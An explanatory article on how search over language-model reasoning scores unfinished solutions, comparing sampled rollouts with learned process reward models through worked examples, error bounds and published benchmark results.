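# Rollouts versus learned value models for scoring steps in language model reasoning search

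## What is a step score, and why does search over reasoning need one?

Large language models solve mathematics and programming problems more reliably when they write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, and often more reliably still when they try several lines of reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways of using extra computation at test time (when a trained model is answering a question) into three families, which are lengthening a single line of reasoning, sampling many complete solutions and choosing among them, and searching over unfinished solutions. A search program has to decide which unfinished solutions to continue and which to drop before any of them has an answer, so it needs a number for each one, called a step score. The score commonly comes either from letting the model finish the solution and looking at the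 result, or from a second model trained to estimate it.

### Policy, step and value

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes reasoning in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent should choose actions to earn reward. The policy is the language model that writes the reasoning, the state is the problem and the steps written so far, and the action is the next step. Each action leads to exactly one new state, since writing a step only adds text. A state without a final answer is a partial solution. The boundaries between steps are a convention. *Rewarding Progress* ends a step at each line break, while *Thought-Level Beam Search for Reasoning* (2026) divides the longer traces of reasoning models at the blank lines inside their thinking section.

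The value of a partial solution *s* is the probability that the policy, continuing from there, reaches a correct final answer:

$$V(s) = P(\text{correct final answer} \mid s, \text{policy})$$

The value depends on both the partial solution and the policy, so the same partial solution usually has a higher value under a stronger policy. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, call this value the prefix success probability, Hariri and colleagues call it the continuation value, and Setlur and colleagues call it the Q-value of the latest step. Some authors define "value" differently. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, set it to 1 if any continuation leads to a correct and validly reasoned solution, and to 0 otherwise. A partial solution that the policy completes correctly once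 in a thousand tries would have a value of 1 under their definition and 0.001 under the formula above.

To illustrate a step score, suppose the problem is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are multiples of neither 3 nor 5. The policy starts in one of two ways, equally often, and each start has two equally likely continuations.

| Partial solution | Latest step | Value |
|---|---|---|
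| Start | The problem alone | 0.50 |
| A | Take the full sum and subtract the multiples of 3 and of 5 | 0.45 |
| A1 | Add back the multiples of 15, which A subtracts twice | 0.80 |
| A2 | Go straight to the arithmetic | 0.10 |
| B | Go through the numbers in blocks | 0.55 |
| B1 | Use blocks of 15, in which the pattern repeats | 0.60 |
| B2 | Use blocks of 10 | 0.50 |

The value of A is the average over its continuations, 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45. A is mathematically sound, but it has a lower value than B because this policy fails to account for the multiples of 15 half the time.

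Process reward models (PRMs) are trained to score each reasoning step. Li and colleagues distinguish PRMs that judge whether a step contains an error from PRMs that estimate whether the policy will complete the solution correctly. A good error judge would pass both A and B, whereas a good estimator of success would prefer B. Setlur and colleagues argue for scoring progress instead, meaning how much a step changes the chance of success. By this measure A1 is the best step in the tree, because it raises the chance by 0.35 while B1 raises it by only 0.05. In their own example, a search that ranks by value keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and discards one that raises it by 0.20, because the harmful step started from a more promising state.

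### Three searches on one tree

Best-of-N does not need the values in the table. It samples N complete solutions, then a scorer reads them and picks one. Each sample in the example is correct half of the time, so with N = 4 the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. This is the highest accuracy best-of-N can reach, and it requires a scorer that always recognises a correct solution. Because scoring starts only after the solutions are written, the policy writes as much text to finish A2 as to finish A1.

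Beam search uses scores earlier, to choose among partial solutions. It holds a fixed number of them, samples continuations of each, scores all the new partial solutions and keeps only the best. Suppose it keeps one, sampling finds both options at each point, and the scores equal the true values. It compares A (0.45) with B (0.55) and keeps B, then compares B1 (0.60) with B2 (0.50) and keeps B1. The finished solution is correct 60% of the time. Although every score was correct, the search never reaches A1, at 0.80, because A's score averages one very good branch with one very bad one. Hariri and colleagues point out that once a search has pruned every ancestor of a correct solution, no later computation can recover that solution.

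A beam of two does better. It keeps A and B, writes all four second steps, then keeps A1 and B1 and finishes both. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92, compared with 0.75 for two independent samples. Beams used in practice are somewhat larger. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) keeps four partial solutions, samples between 4 and 12 continuations of each and retains the best four. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, run up to 40 such rounds, then group the finished solutions by final answer and return the answer whose solutions have the highest total score.

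Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) need not discard any branch for good. As Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, recount, the method comes from computer Go and was a core component of the Go program AlphaGo; language model reasoning uses a version without an opponent. Each round has four phases:

1. Selection: walk down the existing tree, choosing at each state *s* the step *a* with the highest $Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\ln N(s)/N(s,a)}$. Here *Q* is the average score of what the search has found below that step, *N(s)* counts visits to the state, *N(s,a)* counts how often the search has taken the step, and *c* sets how strongly the search favours neglected steps.
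2. Expansion: let the policy write a new step at the point reached.
3. Evaluation: score the new partial solution, either by a rollout (a continuation sampled for the purpose of scoring) or with a learned model.
4. Backpropagation: add the score to the averages of all the steps on the path.

With *c* = 1, one new partial solution per round and scores again equal to the true values, the search adds A and B in rounds one and two, since it tries unvisited steps first. In round three the visit counts are equal, so the search chooses B for its higher score and adds B1, which raises B's average to 0.575. In round four A has one visit and B has two. The formula gives A 0.45 + 1.05 = 1.50 and B 0.575 + 0.74 = 1.32, so the search returns to A. If the policy now writes A1, A's average rises to 0.625, above B's, and MCTS has found the branch that the one-place beam discarded. If the policy writes A2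 instead, A's average drops to 0.275 and the search takes longer to return to A.

Beam search and MCTS both act on scores for partial solutions, but they use the scores differently. Hariri and colleagues note that for pruning, the order of the candidates often matters more than whether their scores match real success rates. A scorer that gave A 0.2 and B 0.3 would lead the beam to the same choice. MCTS adds the score to a bonus on a fixed scale, so the size of the score matters too. Hariri and colleagues also show that a perfect value is the optimal score when the search commits to one partial solution and returns one completion of it. It is not always optimal when the search collects several solutions and then chooses or votes among them, because how much another solution helps depends on which ones the search already has.

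### How far to extend, and what scores the endpoint

Choosing between a rollout and a learned model involves two decisions. The first is how much more the policy writes before scoring: nothing, *k* more steps, or everything up to a final answer. The second is how to score the text at that point: with a learned model, a check (comparing the answer with a known one, or running a program on tests), or a vote among final answers.

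In plain beam search, the PRM scores each partial solution as it stands. In the lookahead search of Snell and colleagues, the policy first writes up to *k* further steps from each candidate, taking the most probable next token each time to reduce noise and stopping early if the solution ends. The PRM then scores the endpoint, and that score becomes the candidate's score. Both methods use the same PRM, so they describe beam search as lookahead with *k* = 0. They expected the extra steps to improve the scores of an accurate PRM, but in their 2024 tests lookahead generally did worse than the other methods at the same generation budget.

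Full rollouts run to a final answer, which published systems score in different ways. Cinquin and colleagues test a form of MCTS that completes each new partial solution and averages the PRM scores of the completed texts. In *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) complete each partial program and run it on test cases. For each step, their tree stores the best result found below it instead of the average. In *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024) score completed solutions by vote.

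| Endpoint scorer | No extension | *k* further steps | To a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Plain PRM in beam search | Lookahead search of Snell and colleagues | MCTS as tested by Cinquin and colleagues |
| Known answer or executable check | Rarely possible | Rarely possible, unless the solution ends within *k* steps | Program search of Zhang and colleagues; training labels for many PRMs |
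| Vote | No answers to count | No answers to count, unless solutions end within *k* steps | MCTS of Qi and colleagues |

Some cells are emptier because a partial solution contains no answer to compare or count. Some problems can still be checked partway through. For example, no later entry can fix a Sudoku grid with two fives in one row. Hariri and colleagues call a test sound for rejection if a partial solution that fails it can't lead to a correct one, and they note that pruning is safe only with sound tests. Learned scores generally don't offer this guarantee.

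### Why a rollout at test time still needs a scorer

Training problems come with answers, so a developer can have the policy finish a partial solution many times, compare each result with the answer, and use the share of successes as a label for training a PRM. This comparison isn't possible at test time, because the answer is unknown. Snell and colleagues note that a ground-truth correctness check is "of course not available upon deployment". For the same reason, *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) estimates a model's chance of answering correctly by sampling and grading its answers, but uses the estimate only as a training target.

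A finished rollout gives an answer but doesn't show whether it is correct. In the example, a careful rollout from A1 ends with 2632, which is correct, and a careless one from A2 ends with 2317. A program given only those two numbers cannot tell which to reward. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems use majority votes, code execution, and language models as judges to evaluate answers.

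Programs are easier to check, because a problem often comes with some test cases. Zhang and colleagues let their search use these public tests, then use a separate set of private tests to measure whether the program works in general. Passing the public tests is good but not conclusive evidence of correctness. Qi and colleagues worked on problems without any such check, and found that small language models rated their own reasoning steps little better than at random. They therefore reward a finished solution by how strongly a majority vote over sampled answers supports its result. But a vote measures only agreement, so it can support a wrong answer. Nine in ten rollouts from A2 fail, and if most of those failures end with 2317, a vote among the rollouts from A2 selects that wrong sum.

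When neither tests nor a vote can score the endpoint of a rollout, a learned model has to. The search then still relies on a learned model, but applies it after the rollout instead of at the intermediate step. Much of the comparison between rollouts and learned value models at test time is therefore about whether to apply the same kind of model early or late.

### Accuracy, cost and exploitation

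Rollouts and learned value models make different kinds of errors when estimating a step's true value. If the true value of B is 0.55, a single rollout from B yields 1 or 0, even with a perfect check at the end, so getting close to 0.55 requires averaging many rollouts. A learned model can return 0.55 immediately, but it can also be consistently too high or too low on a whole class of problems.

Rollouts, however, take more compute than a learned model. The model only has to read the partial solution, while a rollout has to generate new text, most of which the search may never use. Scoring the four second steps in the example with eight full rollouts each requires generating 32 endings, whereas best-of-4 requires four complete solutions.

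Search can also exploit the scorer by finding partial solutions that score high because the scorer is wrong about them. Suppose a learned model overrates tidy arithmetic and gives A2 a score of 0.70 instead of 0.10. The two-place beam now keeps A1 and A2, and the chance that at least one finished solution is correct falls from 0.92 to 0.82. Scoring A2 too low would have done no harm here, since the beam drops A2 even at its correct score. Selection favours candidates whose scores are too high, and a wider search is more likely to include them. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) shows that beam search over reasoning systematically overestimates the candidates it selects when the scorer is noisy. A rollout would expose A2 if the finished solution were compared with the known answer, since this would show that 2317 is wrong. But if a model that overrates tidy arithmetic scored the finished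 solution instead, it could give the same 0.70.

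## How does a rollout score a step, and how far can the score be trusted?

To score a partial solution with rollouts, a search program has the policy finish it *K* times and checks each final answer. The score is the share of correct answers. With $z_i = 1$ if rollout *i* ends correctly and 0 if it doesn't,

$$\hat{V}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i$$

Developers use the same average to label training data for many PRMs. Even if every rollout reaches a final answer and the check never makes a mistake, the score can still be wrong by chance, because *K* rollouts are a small sample of all the endings the policy could generate.

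### The size of the sampling error

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the mean and variance of such averages for texts drawn independently from a language model. Write *p* for the true value of the partial solution. The average is unbiased, so over many repetitions it comes out at *p*. Its variance is $(\mathbb{E}[z^2] - p^2)/K$, and since *z* is always 0 or 1, $z^2$ equals $z$ and the expression simplifies to

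$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{V}) = \frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the true value. It is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it is about 0.18 for *K* = 8 and 0.03 for *K* = 256. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. In the earlier example of summing numbers, B1 has a value of 0.60 and B2 has 0.50. With eight rollouts each, that gap is smaller than the standard error of either score.

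The formula depends on *p*, which is unknown during the search. *Advantage-Guided Gate* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning from images, uses a bound that holds for any *p*. With probability at least 1 − η, the error is no larger than $\sqrt{\ln(2/\eta)/(2K)}$. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.48 for eight rollouts, which rules out very little, and 0.085 for 256. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 at the same confidence takes 185 rollouts. The bound is conservative because it covers the worst case.

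A search that only ranks candidates can tolerate some error, as long as the better step still scores higher. Take two steps with true success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and give each the same number of rollouts:

| Rollouts per step | Worse step scores higher | Tie | Worse step wins or ties | Worse step chosen, with a coin toss for ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 48% | 64% | 40% |
| 4 | 17% | 23% | 41% | 29% |
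| 16 | 9% | 7% | 16% | 13% |

With one rollout each, the two steps get equal scores almost half the time. Going from one rollout to four mostly breaks ties, but a few break in favor of the worse step, so it scores higher outright slightly more often than before. Even with 16 rollouts per step, the search picks the worse step about one time in eight, although the gap of 0.2 is fairly large. When the search compares dozens of candidates instead of two, the top score also tends to belong to a step with lucky rollouts.

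### Hard problems and rows of zeros

When *p* is close to 0, the standard error of a rollout score is small in absolute terms but large relative to *p*. At *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 8, the standard error is 0.035, which is three and a half times *p*, and the chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%.

Suppose another candidate step has *p* = 0.03, three times the weaker step's 0.01. There is a 78% chance that all eight of its rollouts fail. In about 72% of comparisons, both steps score exactly 0 and the search has no basis for choosing between them. When a rollout from the weaker step succeeds, that step's score jumps to at least 0.125, more than twelve times the true value. At *p* = 0.01, a 95% chance of at least one success requires 299 rollouts.

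In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found this kind of failure in practice. They took 3,400 solutions in which people had marked the first wrong step, and had four open models complete each solution eight times from every step. They counted a step as correct if any of the eight completions reached the right answer. Sometimes all eight completions from a correct step failed, so the rollouts placed the first error too early. This happened mostly on problems that the completing model rarely solved from scratch.

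The score is more reliable with more rollouts or a stronger model generating them. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) generally uses a small model for rollouts, because it is much faster and the method only needs to rank steps correctly. On AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science), where the small model performs much worse than the base model, it uses the base model instead.

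### The policy improvement property

Rollouts have a theoretical guarantee that long predates their use with language models. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) describes the standard algorithm, which starts from an existing policy, called the base policy. At each state, the algorithm computes the expected result of taking each available action and then following the base policy, and it takes the action with the best expected result. By the policy improvement property, acting this way from any state does at least as well on average as following the base policy.

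For reasoning, the argument is short. The value of a partial solution is the average of the values of its possible next steps, weighted by how often the policy writes each one. The best of a set of numbers is at least as large as their average:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, V(s,a) \;\le\; \max_a V(s,a)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy writes step *a* next, and $V(s,a)$ is the value after it does. Choosing the best step at each point therefore never lowers the chance of success. It can still miss the best available solution. In the earlier example, the one-place beam did better than the policy alone but missed A1.

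A language model has too many possible next steps for a search to try them all. The result still holds on average when the policy samples a few candidates, because each candidate's expected value is *V(s)* and the best candidate is at least as good as their average.

Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains*, apply the rollout algorithm to text generation to find a highly probable text rather than a correct answer. Their greedy base policy always takes the most probable next word. The rollout version tries different next words, continues greedily to the end after each one, and keeps the word that leads to the most probable complete text. They prove that the result is at least as probable as the greedy text. On random test systems with 100 states, small enough to compute the best possible sequence, versions of the method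 closed roughly 60% to 90% of the gap between the greedy and optimal sequences.

These conditions are unusually favourable. The greedy continuation is always the same and the model gives its exact probability, so there is no sampling error and no doubt about the endpoint. A search for correct answers involves both sampling error and uncertainty about the endpoint.

With few rollouts, the values are inexact. *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) notes that sampled rollouts satisfy the condition for improvement given "an adequate number of samples". In the comparison of 0.6 with 0.4, choosing a step at random gives an average success rate of 0.50, and choosing by exact values gives 0.60. Choosing by one rollout per step gives 0.52, by four 0.54 and by 16 about 0.57. Noise therefore removes most of the gain with one or four rollouts per step, and about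 a quarter of it with 16. Choosing by rollouts still beats choosing at random on average, because the better step wins more often than the worse one, but on any single problem the search may discard the better step.

An imperfect endpoint scorer can do more damage, because its errors don't average out. Suppose the scorer accepts every correct answer, but also half of the wrong answers that follow the 0.4 step and a tenth of those that follow the 0.6 step. The expected scores are then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70 for the worse step and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64 for the better one. With enough rollouts, the search will choose the worse step nearly every time, and its success rate will fall below the 0.50 it would get by choosing at random.

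The proof also requires rollouts that run to the end. Li and Bertsekas note that shortened rollouts are not guaranteed to beat the greedy policy, although they describe the known counterexamples as artificial and apparently rare. In their tests on sequences of 100 steps, 10-step rollouts did nearly as well as full ones. But their score for a shortened rollout was still an exact probability for the steps it covered. In reasoning search, a learned model usually scores the endpoint of a shortened rollout, so that model's errors also affect the score.

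### The value belongs to the policy

Even with unlimited rollouts and a perfect checker, a step's score is only the chance that one particular policy succeeds from that step under particular conditions. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how to assign credit to individual steps, Zhang (2026) stresses that changing the continuation policy, length limit or checker changes the quantity being measured. Averaging more rollouts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct for using the wrong policy.

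Rollout scores for the same step can differ greatly between policies. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one model write the first 100 tokens of solutions to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Another model planted an error in each, such as a misplaced decimal point or a swapped operator, and seven models then continued the same flawed openings. Nemo 12B reached the correct answer 11.4% of the time, Command R7B 20.6% and DeepSeek's R1 90.0%. R1 solved 91.9% of the problems when it started from scratch. Rollouts from R1 would therefore give these flawed openings almost the same average score as a fresh start, whereas rollouts from Nemo would score most of them close to 0.

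A rollout score also depends on the prompt. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) cut solutions off immediately after their first wrong step and had the model that wrote each one continue it eight times. Phi-4, a model with 14.7 billion parameters, recovered in 3.0% of continuations, and in 43.0% when Theron added a sentence saying that the step seemed to contain an error. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 21.4% to 37.0%. The reasoning steps were the same in both conditions, so a search that adds such a sentence to its rollouts but not to the final solution will overestimate the final solution's chance of success.

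Some of this dependence cancels out when ranking steps on a single problem. Ding and colleagues correct for the model's strength by dividing a step's score by the share of attempts in which the model solves the whole problem, capped at 1. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time, a step that scores 0.2 is adjusted to 0.8. The division makes scores more comparable across models and problems, but it doesn't change the order of steps within one problem, except that steps reaching the cap become tied.

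### What temperature 0 changes

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 0 the policy always takes the most probable next token, so all rollouts from the same partial solution produce the same text. One rollout is then enough to get a score with no sampling error. But that score records only whether one particular ending is correct, which is weak evidence of how often sampled endings would be correct.

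Greedy rollouts, which run at temperature 0, and sampled rollouts can rank the same two steps in opposite orders. For example, the greedy ending from step A may be correct when only 30% of sampled endings are, while the greedy ending from step B is wrong and 80% of sampled endings are correct. Greedy rollouts score A as 1 and B as 0, while sampled rollouts score them near 0.30 and 0.80. The greedy scores are the right ones to use if the policy will finish the solution at temperature 0. If it will sample, choosing A over B lowers the chance of success from 0.80 to 0.30. Snell and colleagues accepted this tradeoff in their lookahead search, which extends candidates at temperature 0.

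Mixing temperatures can also make a rollout search do worse than its base policy. *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (2020) shows that rollout with a deterministic base policy does no worse than that policy under a condition called sequential improvement. Roughly, the best ending available after one more step must be at least as good as the ending the base policy would produce from the current step. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) meets this condition if its next step is among the candidates, since continuing from that step reproduces the same ending. A search that samples candidates at a higher temperature may leave that step out, and can then fail on a problem that greedy decoding alone would have solved.

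### Repaired mistakes and wasted good steps

A wrong step can get a high value because the policy may correct the mistake later. The policy may also make a mistake after a sound step, as it often does after step A in the earlier example, and this lowers the sound step's value. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the correctness of the steps so far from the likelihood of eventual success, and cites research suggesting that the two "could be orthogonal", or unrelated.

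That goes too far for ordinary models of moderate size. Theron also cut off error-free solutions at matching depths and compared them with the flawed ones. In both cases, the last step carried the same statement of 95% confidence. Across four models, between 70% and 94% of continuations from sound steps ended correctly, against 2% to 21% from wrong steps. The model solved each problem on some attempts and failed on others, so a low rate after an error doesn't simply mean that the problem was too hard for it. Another language model located the errors. When Theron tested it on human-labelled data, it found the exact step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions, so a few of the supposedly wrong steps may have been sound, but that can't explain such a wide gap.

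Models trained for long reasoning may repair more errors, and R1's results on planted errors fit this, but two smaller reasoning models did much worse in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave them a nearly complete solution to a competition problem as their opening step, sometimes with the final number changed by 1 or 10. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 ended with the correct answer 94.8% of the time when the number was correct and 28.5% when it was wrong. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. Model size probably explains part of the difference from R1. The type of error may also contribute, since a wrong result after a convincing argument gives less reason for doubt than a slip in the opening lines. Silver and colleagues warn that their planted errors may be unusually easy to spot. How much rollouts overrate wrong steps therefore varies with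 both the model and the type of error.

The rule for turning rollouts into a label can make the problem much worse. Many developers mark a step as correct if at least one of *K* rollouts succeeds. If the policy recovers from a wrong step in one in five rollouts, that step is marked correct with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, at *K* = 8. Averaging the rollouts would give the same step a score of about 0.2.

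Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured the effect on labels and tried to remove it. They argue that whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. Their method uses a language model to check each successful rollout for a later step that explicitly corrects the step being scored. If there is one, the rollout counts as a failure for the scored step. With rollouts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this correction raised the labels' F1 against human judgements from 0.521 to 0.685, where F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. Uncorrected labels from the stronger 32-billion-parameter version reached only 0.549.

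Removing repaired solutions brought the labels closer to human judgement, which supports the claim that self-correction leads rollouts to overrate wrong steps. But Xie and colleagues used the one-success rule throughout, so the result doesn't show how much of the original error came from that rule rather than from self-correction. It also doesn't show that the rollouts gave a wrong estimate of the chance of success. If a search needs only a correct final answer, and the same policy will finish the solution, a mistake that the policy reliably repairs deserves a high score. The high score is an error when the reasoning itself must be sound, or when a developer uses the score to train a PRM to detect mistakes.

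Xie and colleagues trained such a PRM on about a million labelled steps. The filter can't correct the labels of sound steps from which the policy failed to reach the right answer, because a failed rollout doesn't show which step was at fault. They therefore added a second correction, in which the partly trained PRM rescores its own training data over several rounds and replaces labels that differ greatly from its scores. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, the average F1 on a scale of 100 was 30.4 with raw rollout labels, 44.3 with the filter and 57.4 with both corrections. In one solution, a step treated 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The PRM trained on raw labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final version gave it 35.8.

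The benefit for choosing answers was smaller. When the PRMs picked one of eight solutions generated by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 71.5% with raw labels to 74.7% with the filter and 75.9% with both corrections. A majority vote among eight solutions, which needs no step scores, reached 75.8%.

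## How does a learned model score a step, and how close does it come to rollouts?

A PRM is usually a language model with a different last layer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) took a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a small one that outputs a single number. The model reads the problem and the steps so far and gives a score at the end of each step. Training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels on a large set of example solutions, so the meaning of a score depends on where the labels came from.

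### Where the labels come from

The best-known human labels come from PRM800K, a dataset that Lightman and colleagues published in 2023. Annotators read model-written solutions to problems from the MATH benchmark and marked each step as correct, wrong or neutral until they reached the first error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that these labels record whether a step is correct, which doesn't necessarily show whether the solution is on the right path. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds that human labels are expensive but don't fit the PRM to a particular policy.

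Math-Shepherd, a dataset and labelling method from Wang and colleagues, uses rollouts instead of human annotators to label each step, checking their final answers against the known one. A soft label is the share of rollouts that succeed. A hard label marks the step correct if at least one does. Ding and colleagues calculate that labelling a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts at eight per step.

OmegaPRM (Luo et al., 2024) saves much of this by using binary search to find the first error. It runs rollouts from the middle of a wrong solution. If any of them succeeds, it looks for the error in the second half, and if none does, in the first half. It then repeats this on the remaining half. Ten steps need three or four checks, or 24 to 32 rollouts at eight per check. But one misleading check, such as a sound step from which every rollout fails, sends the search to the wrong half.

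Outcome-supervised value models (OVMs) need no extra rollouts. Each step's label is the result of the solution it belongs to, 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The first steps of a failed solution are often fine but still get a 0. The labels are right on average, though, because a complete solution is also one rollout from each of its own partial solutions. In the earlier example, 45% of the solutions that pass through A end correctly, so the labels on A average 0.45, which is its value.

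Developers can also have a strong language model read each solution and mark its steps, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge.

| Label source | What the label on a step records | What the model learns to predict | Depends on one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators (PRM800K) | Whether the step is correct | Correctness | No |
| Rollouts, soft labels | Share of *K* endings that are correct | Value | Yes |
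| Rollouts, hard labels | Whether any of *K* endings is correct | Chance that at least one of *K* endings is correct | Yes |
| Final outcome (OVM) | Whether the whole solution ended correctly | Value | Yes |
| Judging model | Whether the judge accepts the step | Correctness, with the judge's mistakes | No |

### A rollout paid for in advance

A PRM trained on soft labels estimates the same quantity as the rollouts behind them. In the usual set-up, which Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, training minimises the cross-entropy between the PRM's score *r* and the share of successful rollouts $\hat{V}$:

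$$-\left[\hat{V}\log r + (1-\hat{V})\log(1-r)\right]$$

This expression is linear in $\hat{V}$, so its average over many sets of rollouts depends only on the average of $\hat{V}$, which is the true value *V(s)*. The average loss is therefore lowest at *r = V(s)* despite the sampling noise in the labels, whether each label comes from eight rollouts or one.

In practice, the model pools rollouts across problems. A training set holds very many partial solutions, and a model that gives similar scores to similar ones averages their labels, as if each had received far more than eight rollouts. At test time, the model processes a new partial solution once and returns a score based on rollouts already run on other problems. This score approximates the result of running new rollouts, and it is accurate to the extent that the new partial solution resembles those in the training set.

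Hard labels change the training target from a step's value *V* to the probability that at least one rollout succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − *V*)⁸ with eight rollouts. For A1 and B2 in the example, whose values are 0.80 and 0.50, this gives more than 0.999 and 0.996. A1 still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.30 to less than 0.005, so even a small fitting error could reverse the order. A2, with a value of 0.10, still gets 0.57. Hard labels separate steps from which the policy almost never succeeds from all the others, but give little information about which of the others is best.

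Qiao and colleagues split the error of such a PRM into two parts. Write $V_1$ for the value under the policy that produced the labels and $V_2$ for the value under the policy that the search uses:

$$r(s) - V_2(s) = \left[r(s) - V_1(s)\right] + \left[V_1(s) - V_2(s)\right]$$

The first bracket is the fitting error. The second is the difference between the two policies, which remains even if the PRM has learned its labels perfectly. To isolate the fitting error, Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on problems with images and compared its scores with labels from the same policy that produced its training labels. The errors were spread around zero on problems like those in training, but were much larger on a held-out geometry dataset. They then ran 16 rollouts from each partial solution with a weaker, 2-billion-parameter model. The PRM's scores were too high on average, as expected if its labels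 came from a better policy, and the excess was greater on unfamiliar problems. Testing the weaker model on unfamiliar problems changes both the policy and the problems, so the policy alone can't be assumed to explain that larger excess.

More computation at test time helps with neither part. A search can run more rollouts to make a rollout score more precise, but running the same PRM on the step again returns the same score.

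### Correct steps and promising steps

The Qwen team compared the label sources by training one PRM on each. Two of the PRMs used the same 860,000 solutions, with steps labelled by rollouts for one and by a 72-billion-parameter judge model for the other. The team then tested every PRM on ProcessBench, which measures error finding, and on best-of-8, where only the final answer of the chosen solution counts.

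| Labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The last three rows rank in opposite orders on ProcessBench and best-of-8. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rollout labels are inferior for training PRMs, and the evidence supports this for finding errors. It is much weaker evidence against rollouts as estimates of value, because ProcessBench doesn't test value. A PRM that returned the exact value of every step would still lose points on sound steps from which the policy rarely reaches the right answer, and on wrong steps from which it usually recovers.

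The detailed results partly fit this explanation. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollout labels did best, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, its F1 fell to 19.8, against 44.3 for human labels. It accepted only 54.4% of the error-free solutions there, while the PRM trained on judge labels accepted 95.4%. Rollouts from sound steps often fail on problems that hard, so false alarms are expected. But the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, which also uses rollout labels, doesn't fit this pattern. It accepted 95.0% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions and found the first error in just 4.0% of the flawed ones, so the details of the dataset matter as well as the type of label.

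Best-of-8 is closer to a test of value, since it scores only the final answer. When annotators checked solutions with correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, they found wrong steps in many of them, and more often on harder problems. A PRM that correctly rejects such a solution can lose a point on best-of-8. On the ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, the PRM trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of cases, averaged over four benchmarks, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd in 3.8%.

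Still, the reversal on best-of-8 is only one percentage point, and a majority vote among the eight solutions beat all the PRMs in the table with 66.2%. Rollout labels also came first despite a scoring rule that put them at a disadvantage. The Qwen team scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, which makes sense when each score is the chance that one step is correct. Values, however, are successive forecasts of a single event, the correct final answer, so multiplying them counts the same event again at every step. The team found that using only the last step's score worked better for PRMs with rollout labels and worse for the others.

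Neither test asks whether a PRM ranks *unfinished* solutions by their chance of success, which is what a search needs.

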